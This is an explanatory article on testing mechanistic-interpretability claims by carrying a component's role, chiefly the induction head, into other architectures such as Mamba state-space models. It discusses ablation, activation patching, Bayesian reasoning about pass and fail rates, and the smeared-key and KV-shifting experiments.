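# Testing interpretability claims by carrying a component's role into a different architecture

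## What it means to attribute a function to part of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. A typical finding assigns a function to one component, for example that a certain part of a language model copies the word that followed the last occurrence of the current word. Most findings come from transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and often from a single trained model. One way to check such a finding is to test it in a network with a different architecture. If the function explains the behaviour, adding it to the other network, or removing the need for it there, should change what that network does in a predictable way.

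A transfer test checks a claim about a component's function by carrying that function into a different architecture. A component's function, or role, consists of what the component takes in, what it puts out, and which behaviour depends on it. Researchers first describe the role in the source architecture and then test it in the target architecture.

The check has become more pressing because many language models in use are no longer pure transformers. State-space models (SSMs), the best known being the Mamba family, summarize earlier input in a fixed-size state, and hybrid models combine such layers with some attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers developed and evaluated interpretability methods mostly on transformer language models. It lists as an open problem whether the field's concepts, tools and findings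 are specific to transformers or apply to neural computation more generally. Until researchers settle this question for a given mechanism, a safety check that relies on the mechanism is of uncertain value on a hybrid model.

### Two ways of carrying information forward

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at each position, so that vector is always the original token vector plus all updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel in which any later layer can read what an earlier layer added.

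A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Attention heads do the moving between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to $t$, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

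$$M=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_t=W_O\sum_{s\le t}M_{ts}\,v_s$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the averaged value back into the residual stream. The computation splits cleanly in two, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and an account of what a head does has to cover both parts. Queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while values and $W_O$ determine what information moves.

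An SSM layer has no queries that range over the whole past. It updates a state at every token:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t$$

The layer then reads its output from the new state, as $y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t$. Here $A_t$ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ how the new input $x_t$ enters the state, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. In early SSMs these matrices were the same at every step. In Mamba they depend on the input, which allows a layer to store one token and mostly ignore the next. The state stays the same size however long the text gets, whereas a transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token. This saves memory, but Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, describe the compressed state as a limit on exact retrieval of past items, which is where SSMs lag behind transformers.

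The two designs look too different for their parts to be comparable. But if one substitutes the update rule into itself, again and again, the state disappears from the equations. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, derive the result:

$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}M_{ts}\,x_s,\qquad M_{ts}=C_t^{\top}A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}B_s$$

The input at position $s$ is multiplied by $B_s$, then by one $A$ for each later step up to $t$, and finally by $C_t$. If the state is a single number and every $A$ is 0.9, an input from ten tokens back keeps about 35% of its original influence.

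An attention head and an SSM layer both amount to a mixing matrix, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each sending one. Researchers can therefore ask whether an SSM layer puts its weight where an attention head would have put it, and Bick and colleagues base their comparison of the two on this. The two designs differ in which matrices they can produce. An SSM passes information from earlier positions to later ones through a state of $N$ numbers, so any block of its matrix on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$, a limit that softmax attention does not have.

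Heads also don't correspond one-to-one with layers. Mamba runs a separate recurrence for every channel, so *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) counts about a thousand times as many mixing matrices in Mamba as in a transformer. A mixing matrix also shows only where information comes from, so two components with the same matrix can carry different information.

### The induction head

The induction head has the best-studied role in a language model. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Researchers write this as [A][B]...[A] → [B]. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines such a head by two properties, both measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to tokens that earlier followed the current one (prefix matching), and it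 raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make this a hard test because the model can't use what it learned in training about which words go together.

Two heads in different layers do the work:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position that holds B now also carries the information "preceded by A".
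2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from that added information. When A comes round again, its query matches the key at B's position, and the head copies B.

The mechanism works by shifting the keys by one token. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer transformer without MLPs and confirmed it from the weights. The matching and copying matrices both had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that relate a token to itself. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces the same two steps in another small trained model.

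The role also predicts mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared models shortly before and after induction heads form in training, using the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Afterwards, the models were better at finishing the recurring name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This normally takes two attention layers because, in the first layer, the key at B's position depends only on B and its place in the text, not on A. A one-layer model can still promote a token because it occurred earlier and often follows the current one in general, but it has no good way to look up what followed the current token in this particular text. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a proof of this limitation. The proof uses a sequence of marker–bit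 pairs in which one marker is a question mark and the rest are zeros. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the right answer is the bit that followed the first one. In a single layer, what the bits contribute to the final output cannot depend on which marker was the question mark, so one message summarising all the bits must be long enough to recover any of them. The number of heads times the vector size times the bits of precision therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector size suffice, and only the precision grows, with the logarithm of the length.

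The proof applies to standard attention. Mixing each key with the previous one removes the obstacle, and Olsson and colleagues used this small change in one of the earliest transfer tests.

A second mechanism can fill the same role. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that, in OpenAI's GPT-2, the first head finds the earlier copy of A and copies its position number to the current token. The induction head then adds one to that number and attends to the token at the resulting position. This mechanism has the same input, output and behaviour as the first, but it doesn't shift any keys.

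### How researchers attribute a role

Attention patterns usually provide the first hint of a head's function because they are easy to compute. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looks for previous-token heads by averaging the weight that a head puts on the token immediately before the current one. He adds that this pattern is necessary for the role but not sufficient. Heads often attend to a default token when nothing matches, and because that token's value vector is small, a large attention weight can add almost nothing to the head's output.

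Ablation, which means switching a component off and measuring what the model loses, gives stronger evidence. Bick and colleagues set the output of each head in a trained transformer to zero, one head at a time, and rank the heads by how far accuracy falls on a synthetic retrieval task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists average activations, random noise and values from another run as alternatives to zero. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations and found that in small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, the use of earlier input to improve predictions. They did not ablate their full-scale models. They also warn that when two heads have similar functions, removing either one may change little, so a small drop does not prove that a head has no function.

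Ablation shows that a component matters for a behaviour, but it reveals much less about what the component contributes. To investigate that, researchers use the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. They run the model on one input while overwriting some of its activations with those from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Some writers count ablations as patching too, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to keep the term for swaps between inputs. In a simple example from the paper on the software library *pyvene* (2024), GPT-2 processes "The capital of Spain is" with a few activations taken from "The capital of Italy is". If the prediction moved from Madrid towards Rome, those activations would carry information about the country.

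Applied to the induction head, the method gives a sharper prediction than ablation, which here could only destroy one of the model's predictions. In a text where A immediately precedes B and the final token, C, has not occurred before, an induction head has nothing to match and should stay inactive. Researchers can then replace the previous-token head's output at B's position with its output from a second text, where C precedes B. If the head's role is to record the preceding token, the model should begin to predict B after C, although no token in the first text has changed.

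Researchers also need a task that isolates the behaviour, and for retrieval from context they usually use associative recall. The model sees a list of key–value pairs and must then give the value of a queried key. With single-token keys and values, this is the [A][B]...[A] pattern again, and because the experimenter draws the pairs at random, the answer can only come from the context. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on this task in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. Transformers and a model called Based solved it fully, Mamba and DeltaNet came close, and H3 and Hyena failed. Researchers cannot tell from these scores alone why some architectures succeed or whether the successful ones use the same internal mechanism. In Mamba, the short convolutions turned out to perform the role that one might have attributed to the state.

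### A claim about one model and a claim about many

"Head 8 in layer 1 of this transformer completes repeated sequences" is a claim about one head in one model. Attention patterns, ablations and swaps in that model can support it very well, and findings about Mamba don't affect whether it is true. "Networks that retrieve from context do so by means of an induction role" is a more general claim that covers networks nobody has examined yet. Only a claim of this kind predicts anything about another architecture.

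Papers easily slip from describing a single case to claiming a general law. Trott calls the description of a single case idiographic and the search for general laws nomothetic, terms borrowed from the human sciences, and argues that interpretability mostly aims at laws while studying cases. Olsson and colleagues are unusually explicit about this gap. For small models without MLPs, they call their evidence strong and causal, both for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and for the claim that these heads account for most of it. For large models, the evidence for the second claim is correlational.

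Studying more models of the same type provides only limited help. Trott examined nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open transformers. Strong previous-token heads appeared very consistently across runs and sizes at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, while their position in the network varied considerably more. This is decent evidence for a law about transformers, or at least about Pythia. But all these networks have attention, so the regularity could come from the task of predicting text or from the components available for doing it, and both explanations make the same predictions within a single architecture.

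Comparing components across architectures also requires deciding what counts as the same role. Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond: in function, in when they develop during training, in their position, in their relations to other components, and in the region of weight space they occupy. Position and weight space mean little when the target has no attention heads. Function can carry over, and so can some relations, such as one component preparing what another looks up. A definition of the role can be too narrow. If the role of an induction head included the shifted key, a transformer that used the second mechanism found in GPT-2 could behave exactly as expected and still lack the role. A definition can also be too loose. If "induction" means only that the network gets [A][B]...[A] right, no experiment could show that a network that succeeds lacks the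 role.

### Three things that go by the name of transfer

Much of the work on interpretability in new architectures is about tools. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way), methods for editing stored facts, and other techniques to state-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. For example, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used methods familiar from transformers to find places where information in Mamba passes through a few dominant groups of activations, then multiplied those activations by a constant. Performance rose by 8.27% on average across seven SSMs and six benchmarks. This is good evidence that the tools work in SSMs, but it doesn't establish whether Mamba contains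 components like those researchers find with the same tools in a transformer.

Other researchers try to map contents from one model to another by finding a translation between their activations, so that a feature or steering vector found in one can be used in the other. This depends on the two models representing similar things in similar ways. The hypothesis of converging representations, one of the core assumptions that Barez and colleagues examine, suggests that they would. But two networks could represent a country in matching ways and still retrieve its capital by different steps.

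Transferring a role to a different architecture tests whether the new network needs the same steps. For induction, this means testing whether a network without attention, given [A][B]...[A], also needs one part that attaches A's identity to B and another that uses that identity to look up B. It also means testing whether adding a missing part makes the network predict B.

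## What a transfer test predicts and what its outcome can show

To find out whether a network without attention needs the same steps as a transformer, researchers have to turn the claimed role into a prediction that could fail. This takes five steps, shown here for the induction head:

1. State the role without mentioning the component that first performed it. For induction, this means attaching to each token the identity of the one before it and using that identity to find the token to predict, with no reference to heads, keys or layers.
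2. Work out what an architecture must contain to perform the role. A standard transformer needs its second attention layer only to bring the preceding token into the keys, as Olsson and colleagues note. Anything that mixes neighbouring tokens ahead of the lookup might do, including Mamba's short convolution, a small filter over the last few tokens.
3. Alter or build the target so that it gains or loses this ingredient, and change as little else as possible.
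4. Predict a result that rival accounts do not predict. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer transformer that gains the missing ingredient should show the abrupt improvement that normally only deeper models show. If they are one source among several, Olsson and colleagues reasoned, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.
5. Measure both the behaviour and the internal structure.

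Researchers should write down a numerical prediction before they run the test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it yields testable predictions. A claim like "this head is an induction head" barely meets that condition, because it leaves open how strongly the head must match and copy. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends choosing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly weaken a claim that misses its threshold. For a transfer test, this means stating how much of the behaviour should appear in the target, on which task, and after how much training.

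### Five designs

Transfer tests differ in what researchers change and in what they expect to follow.

| Design | Change to the target | Prediction | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the role easier to learn | Add an ingredient that the role needs, then train as usual | The role forms, and the behaviour appears earlier or for the first time | Sufficiency |
| Build the role in by hand | Insert a layer designed to perform the role | Performance rises on tasks that need the role | Sufficiency |
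| Move the component across | Insert the trained component from the source | The target gains a behaviour that it lacked | Sufficiency |
| Meet the supposed need by other means | Supply what a structure supposedly provides through a different device | The structure no longer forms, and performance holds | Why the structure forms |
| Remove what the role requires | Take out a part that the role depends on | The behaviour disappears or never develops | Necessity |

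Researchers sometimes only make a role easier to learn, as Olsson and colleagues did by letting each key include the previous token's key. The model still has to learn the role during training, so a pass also suggests that training tends to produce the role once the architecture allows it.

Researchers who build a layer by hand know exactly what they have added. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) used hand-built n-gram heads, which match the last n tokens, whereas an ordinary induction head matches only one. But the original component may do more than the researchers thought to put in the layer.

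Moving the component itself has the opposite weakness, because a trained component keeps all its functions, including any that nobody has described. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) put attention heads from a transformer into an SSM. A pass shows that the target model lacked something the head contains, but the researchers may still be wrong about what it was.

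Meeting the need by other means tests explanations for why a structure exists. If a structure forms because the network needs something, training should stop producing it once the network gets the same thing elsewhere. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that extremely large activation values disappeared from GPT-2 when the researchers trained it with explicit biases in its attention. Removing what a role requires is closer to ordinary ablation, except that researchers usually retrain the target afterwards, as Arora and colleagues did with Mamba after removing its short convolutions. Because retraining allows the network to learn another solution, a failure after retraining is stronger evidence that the role requires what was removed than a failure right after the removal.

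### Sufficiency, necessity and use

A role is sufficient for a behaviour in a given architecture if adding the role produces the behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour can't arise without it. A model uses the role if its own behaviour on ordinary inputs depends on some component performing it. Transfer tests mostly provide evidence about sufficiency and necessity, although interpretability researchers mostly want to know about use.

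Whether a component is sufficient always depends on the host architecture. An inserted head might work only because an earlier part of the host prepares its input, and a different host might lack that part. A gain also doesn't prove that nothing in the host already performed the same role. *In-Context Language Learning* found that n-gram heads improved several architectures but improved the transformer most, lowering its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 6.7%. Transformers already learn heads of this kind, so the inserted ones may have strengthened an existing ability.

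Whether a component is necessary also depends on the task. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, Mamba failed to learn associative recall without short convolutions. They then tried Associative Treecall, a harder-looking task in which a grammar generates the text and a key need not stand next to its value. Mamba learned to retrieve in this task without short convolutions, using a two-layer induction mechanism like that of a transformer. The short convolution's role may still have been necessary for both tasks, because a different component took over the job of attaching the key. Researchers who delete a component therefore also have to check that nothing else has taken over its role before concluding that the role is necessary.

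A role that is both sufficient and necessary in another network might still not be what the original model uses. The original may have a second route to the same behaviour, and a test in another network gives no information about which route it takes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several explanations can fit the same evidence even when researchers examine the original network directly. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Several subnetworks reproduced the full network's behaviour without error, and several incompatible algorithms passed every interchange intervention. Larger models might constrain the explanation more. But if perfect scores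 inside a network don't identify its algorithm, success in a different network can't either.

Strong evidence of one kind also provides little support for the others. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined attention heads in three language models to test whether a head's activation carries a requested computation from one prompt to another. In Qwen, a family of open transformers, ablating a small set of heads damaged arithmetic on clock times, and restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Moving that head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but moving in a state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head apparently carried general context from the prompt, so the natural reading, that it carried "addition",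 was wrong even though the head mattered. Each of Quirke's transfers took place within a single model, which is the most favourable host possible.

To show convincingly that the source model uses the component in this role, researchers therefore need to intervene in that model on its ordinary inputs. A transfer test adds evidence that the role, as stated, has the effect they think it has, and that it would have that effect outside the network where they found it.

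### How much a pass or a failure should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a test can teach. Let $R$ be the claim that the role underlies the behaviour in a class of architectures that includes the target. After a pass, its probability is

$$P(R\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\text{pass}\mid R)\,P(R)+P(\text{pass}\mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of $R$ starts at 0.5, and that the test passes with probability 0.8 if $R$ is true and 0.4 if it is false. Of 1,000 such claims, 500 are true and 400 of these pass. The other 500 are false and 200 of them pass. A pass therefore raises the probability of $R$ to 400/600, or about 0.67. Of the 400 claims that fail, 100 are true, so a failure lowers the probability to 0.25.

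Suppose researchers add a control that cuts the false-pass rate from 0.4 to 0.1, for example by also inserting a component of the same size that does not perform the role. Only 50 false claims then pass, so a pass raises the probability that a claim is true to 400/450, or 0.89. A failure lowers it to 100/550, or 0.18. The control makes both outcomes more informative, although the test is no better at detecting true claims.

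The prior probability that a role will transfer should depend on the role. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal representations of different language models and found high similarity in the layers before a model settles on its answer (0.875 out of a maximum of 1) and low similarity afterwards (0.274). It concludes that findings about input processing, including induction heads, should generalize across architectures, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. This is a reason for a higher prior on roles in earlier layers, but it can't replace the test, because similar representations don't imply similar mechanisms.

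The false-pass rate is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on how researchers search for an insertion point. If they try ten points, each with an independent 0.1 chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is about 65%. Reporting only the best point then makes a weak test look strong. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo builds her account of evidence around this problem. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that data support a hypothesis only if it agrees with them and would very probably have done worse on the test had it been false. In the example above, the probability that a false hypothesis would have done worse is 0.6 without the control and 0.9 with it.

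Mayo would not accept the calculation as a whole, though. She wants to know how well a test has probed a claim, which she distinguishes from how probable the claim is. She also objects to tests that compare a hypothesis with a single rival. In one of her examples, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over it, yet hardly tests the 90% figure. Transfer tests can lead to the same mistake. If a network improves after gaining a way to mix neighbouring tokens, the result is strong evidence against the idea that it relied only on word pairs memorized in training, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that mixing neighbours helps for some reason unrelated to induction. The 0.4 in the example has to cover every way the claim could be false, including ones nobody has thought of.

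### Why a failure is ambiguous

When the predicted behaviour doesn't appear, the claim about the role may be wrong, or the researchers may have embedded the role badly. The prediction assumes that the target provides inputs the new component can read, that later layers can use its output, that training lasts long enough, and that the task requires the role.

This is an instance of the Duhem problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists always test hypotheses in groups, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not which part. The problem is worse when embedding is harder. In the controlled test from before, with its false-pass rate of 0.1, if embedding were so unreliable that even a real role passed only 40% of the time, a pass would still raise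 the probability that the role is real from 0.5 to 0.80, while a failure would lower it only to 0.40. Moving a component between very different architectures is probably closer to this case than to the earlier one, so a success there should usually be stronger evidence than a failure.

Blaming the embedding is reasonable if it leads to a further test. When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also postulated a planet called Vulcan to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and the anomaly remained until general relativity explained it. Interpretability researchers can likewise say what is wrong with the embedding, fix it and run the test again.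 They can also check that their procedure works on a component whose function they already know, though this only shows that it works under similar conditions.

### When agreement between architectures counts

If a role passes the transfer test in several architectures, the case for a general mechanism gets stronger. How much stronger depends on what the architectures have in common. The biologist Richard Levins argued similarly in 1966 that if simplified models of nature share a biological core but make different false assumptions, a result they all reach probably comes from the core.

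In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) gave the idea a simple probabilistic form. If each of $n$ methods independently misleads with probability $p$, all of them mislead together with probability $p^n$. Two independent tests, each with a false-pass rate of 0.4, would both pass falsely 16% of the time. But Orzack and Sober objected that Levins's models share a core by design, so their results cannot be independent. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) argues that even revised versions of the independence condition fail in most cases of this kind. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes that the condition fails but argues that robustness still has benefits.

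In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach proposes an account of those benefits that does not require independence. On this account, a new test adds support when it differs from earlier ones in a way that rules out a rival explanation. His example is Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles in a fluid. Robert Brown first saw it in pollen grains of one plant, then tried other pollen, other organic matter and finally inorganic particles. The experiments were nearly identical, but each change ruled out a possible cause, such as the shape of the first grains or a vital force in living matter.

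Schupbach draws on a formula by Paul Horwich. If the favoured hypothesis $H_1$ implies the result $E$, and $H_2,\dots,H_k$ are all the alternatives, then

$$P(H_1\mid E)=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{k}P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}$$

Suppose that a role has appeared in one transformer. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the task requires the role, and give it an illustrative probability, again, of 0.5. Two rival hypotheses, that the role is a by-product of attention and that it is a by-product of the training data, get 0.25 each. Finding the role in a second transformer trained on the same data leaves these probabilities unchanged, since both rivals predict it too. Finding it in an SSM trained on the same data has a probability of perhaps 0.2 under the attention hypothesis, so this result raises the probability of $H_1$ to about 0.63. If the SSM's training data also differ, and the result has a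 probability of 0.2 under the data hypothesis too, the probability of $H_1$ rises to 0.83. Schupbach notes that real cases rarely fit the formula's assumptions. Researchers seldom have a complete list of alternatives, and more than one alternative may be true. For instance, attention and training data could both contribute to a role.

Existing comparisons often change the architecture but keep other possible causes of similarity the same. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) matched interpretable features in a small Pythia transformer with features in a Mamba model of similar size. The average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match was 0.74 in Mamba and 0.76 in a second Pythia model with a different random seed, so changing the architecture made little difference. But Pythia and Mamba used the same tokenizer and training text. The comparison is therefore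 good evidence that attention doesn't cause the similarity, but it can't rule out the shared data as the cause.

Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, connects the two models even more closely. Bick and colleagues found that a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B had its main retrieval heads in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as in Llama, as one would expect if it had inherited the arrangement. They also found a similar mechanism in Falcon-Mamba-7B. That agreement deserves more weight because Falcon-Mamba-7B did not learn from Llama.

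### A mechanism can be real in one architecture only

Neural networks might retrieve information from context in several ways, which is a good reason not to demand that every role transfer. The philosophy of mind has a similar thesis, multiple realizability, which holds that different physical states can realize the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all plausibly feel pain although their brains differ greatly, so pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state. Likewise, a role that is absent from Mamba could still be the one a transformer uses. A failed transfer would then refute only the claim that every network that retrieves information from context needs that role.

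David Lewis replied to Putnam that identities hold relative to a domain. Pain may be one thing in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs, just as the winning lottery number differs from week to week. Temperature, a standard scientific example, corresponds to different molecular motions in a gas and in a solid. On this view, "induction heads perform retrieval in transformers" is a respectable scientific claim even if SSMs retrieve differently. But researchers should state the domain before the test. If they narrow the claim to transformers after it fails in Mamba, and to one family of transformers after the next failure, no transfer test can count against it.

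Apparent cases of multiple realization also need checking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes ferrets whose optic nerves researchers had redirected to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could respond to visual stimuli, which seemed to show that a different part of the brain could do the work of the visual cortex. Sceptics replied that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. The old mechanism may have partly regrown there. Mamba's return to two-layer induction after losing its short convolutions could be read similarly, and in neural networks researchers can check this by intervening on the activations directly.

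## Making a role easier to learn: the smeared-key test of induction heads

An ordinary transformer needs two attention layers to form an induction head. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer is enough, and used this change to test the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers.

They measure in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts late and early in a text. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The in-context learning score is the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th:

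$$\text{score}=L_{500}-L_{50}$$

The score is normally negative, and a wider gap means more in-context learning. In models with at least two layers, the gap widened from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss measured with the natural logarithm) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then hardly changed. With a gap of 0.4, the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed over the same period. They never formed in one-layer models, and the gap there stayed small.

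One would expect this pattern if induction heads caused the improvement, but Olsson and colleagues point out another explanation. During that stretch, a model may be learning to combine heads in different layers. This ability would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms, and those others could cause most of the improvement. Comparing one-layer models with deeper ones can't show which explanation is right, because a one-layer model lacks both induction heads and the ability to combine heads across layers.

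### How a smeared key replaces a layer

The solution was to give a one-layer model the ingredient that induction needs and nothing else that a second layer provides. In the smeared-key architecture, each head $h$ blends the key at position $j$ with the key just before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Each head $h$ has one trainable number $\alpha^h$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a proportion between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key.

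To see why this is enough, take a text that contains X A B, continues for a while, and ends in Y A. Suppose each token has its own vector of length one, at right angles to all the others, and the head uses these vectors as both keys and queries. The query at the final A is then the vector $a$, and the head compares it with every key. If $\sigma(\alpha)=0.1$, each key consists mostly of the preceding token:

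| Position | Ordinary key | Match with $a$ | Smeared key | Match with $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | $a$ | 1 | $0.1a+0.9x$ | 0.1 |
| B | $b$ | 0 | $0.1b+0.9a$ | 0.9 |
| Final A | $a$ | 1 | $0.1a+0.9y$ | 0.1 |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the earlier A and the final A, and B doesn't match at all. With smeared keys, B matches best. If the head multiplies the matches by 10 before the softmax, and the text has 100 unrelated tokens with a match of zero, B's position receives about 99% of the attention. Only the keys are blended, so the value at that position still represents B, and the head can copy B into the prediction. All three positions would tie at $\sigma(\alpha)=0.5$, so the head has to learn a $\sigma(\alpha)$ well below one half.

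The broad claim predicts that a one-layer smeared-key model will show the abrupt improvement, and that deeper smeared-key models may show it earlier. Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, each alongside an ordinary model trained in exactly the same way. The one-layer smeared-key model showed the abrupt improvement, unlike its ordinary counterpart, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than its counterpart.

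The one-layer result is the more informative of the two. A model with a single attention layer can't combine heads across layers, so that ability can't explain its improvement. Extra capacity is also an implausible explanation, since the change adds only 12 parameters to a model with 12 heads. Any help that smeared keys give with word sequences memorized in training should mostly cancel out of the score, because it should be about as useful at the 50th token as at the 500th.

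A second control would have made the test stronger, for example a one-layer model with a similarly small change that doesn't help with induction. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once. For small models, they rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence both that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that these heads account for most of it. For large models, they rate it as weak evidence for both claims. They think the experiment suggests that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, though larger models could add other mechanisms or change mechanisms later in training.

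### Similar test loss, different algorithms

Good performance by a smeared-key model doesn't guarantee that it uses its keys for induction. In a small follow-up experiment, attention-only models learned to predict sequences of 24 letters, each made of a random block of six letters repeated four times. The one-layer smeared-key model reached a loss of 1.24 on new sequences, and an ordinary two-layer model reached 1.40. Neither loss could get close to zero because the first block is random.

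The weights and attention patterns suggested that the two models worked differently. The two-layer model apparently shifted its keys by one position and looked for the first copy of the letter that should come next. In the smeared-key model, two of the four heads mostly copied the letter five places back, and the other two suppressed recent letters. When a block of six letters repeats, the letter five places back is always the right answer, so a model can solve this task by counting positions, without matching letters.

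This analysis led to a prediction about sequences unlike those in training. After two different blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, the two-layer model should expect the first block to return and the smeared-key model the second. The losses on the following 12 letters were:

| Which block returns, twice | One-layer smeared-key model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| The second | 0.73 | 6.42 |

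Each model did better on the continuation that the analysis had predicted for it, the two-layer model by a wide margin and the smeared-key model by a slight one. A model that only copied from five places back would get six letters wrong in a row when the first block returned, and its loss would probably be much higher than 0.99. Position therefore probably doesn't fully explain what the smeared-key model learned.

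The fixed period makes this task a poor test of induction. Another toy experiment varied the block length between 16 and 48 tokens from sequence to sequence. An ordinary one-layer model with two heads learned only to attend to a broad region about one block back. When the second head could read the first head's output within the same layer, the model formed an induction head. This agrees with the smeared-key result, because in both cases the lookup needs information about the preceding token, but that information doesn't have to come from a separate layer.

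### Shifting values as well as keys

Later researchers used the same idea to build better language models, and in doing so ran the test at much larger scales. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, let each head mix neighbouring values as well as neighbouring keys:

$$\hat k_j=\alpha_1k_j+\alpha_2k_{j-1},\qquad \hat v_j=\beta_1v_j+\beta_2v_{j-1}$$

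These four learned numbers can take any value, including negative ones. Induction corresponds to $\alpha_1=0$ and $\beta_1=1$ with the other two at 1 and 0, which pairs the previous token's key with the current token's value. Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer can represent their formal definition of an induction head exactly. The standard construction they compare it with needs two layers and twice the width, and only approximates the definition.

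They then trained models of about 20 million parameters on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which any repeated token was followed by the same token as before. An ordinary one-layer transformer had great difficulty learning this rule. A one-layer model with KV shifting learned it perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Going from two ordinary layers to four did not speed up learning. When they cut the width to eight dimensions, the ordinary two-layer model did very badly, while the one-layer KV-shifting model still learned the rule.

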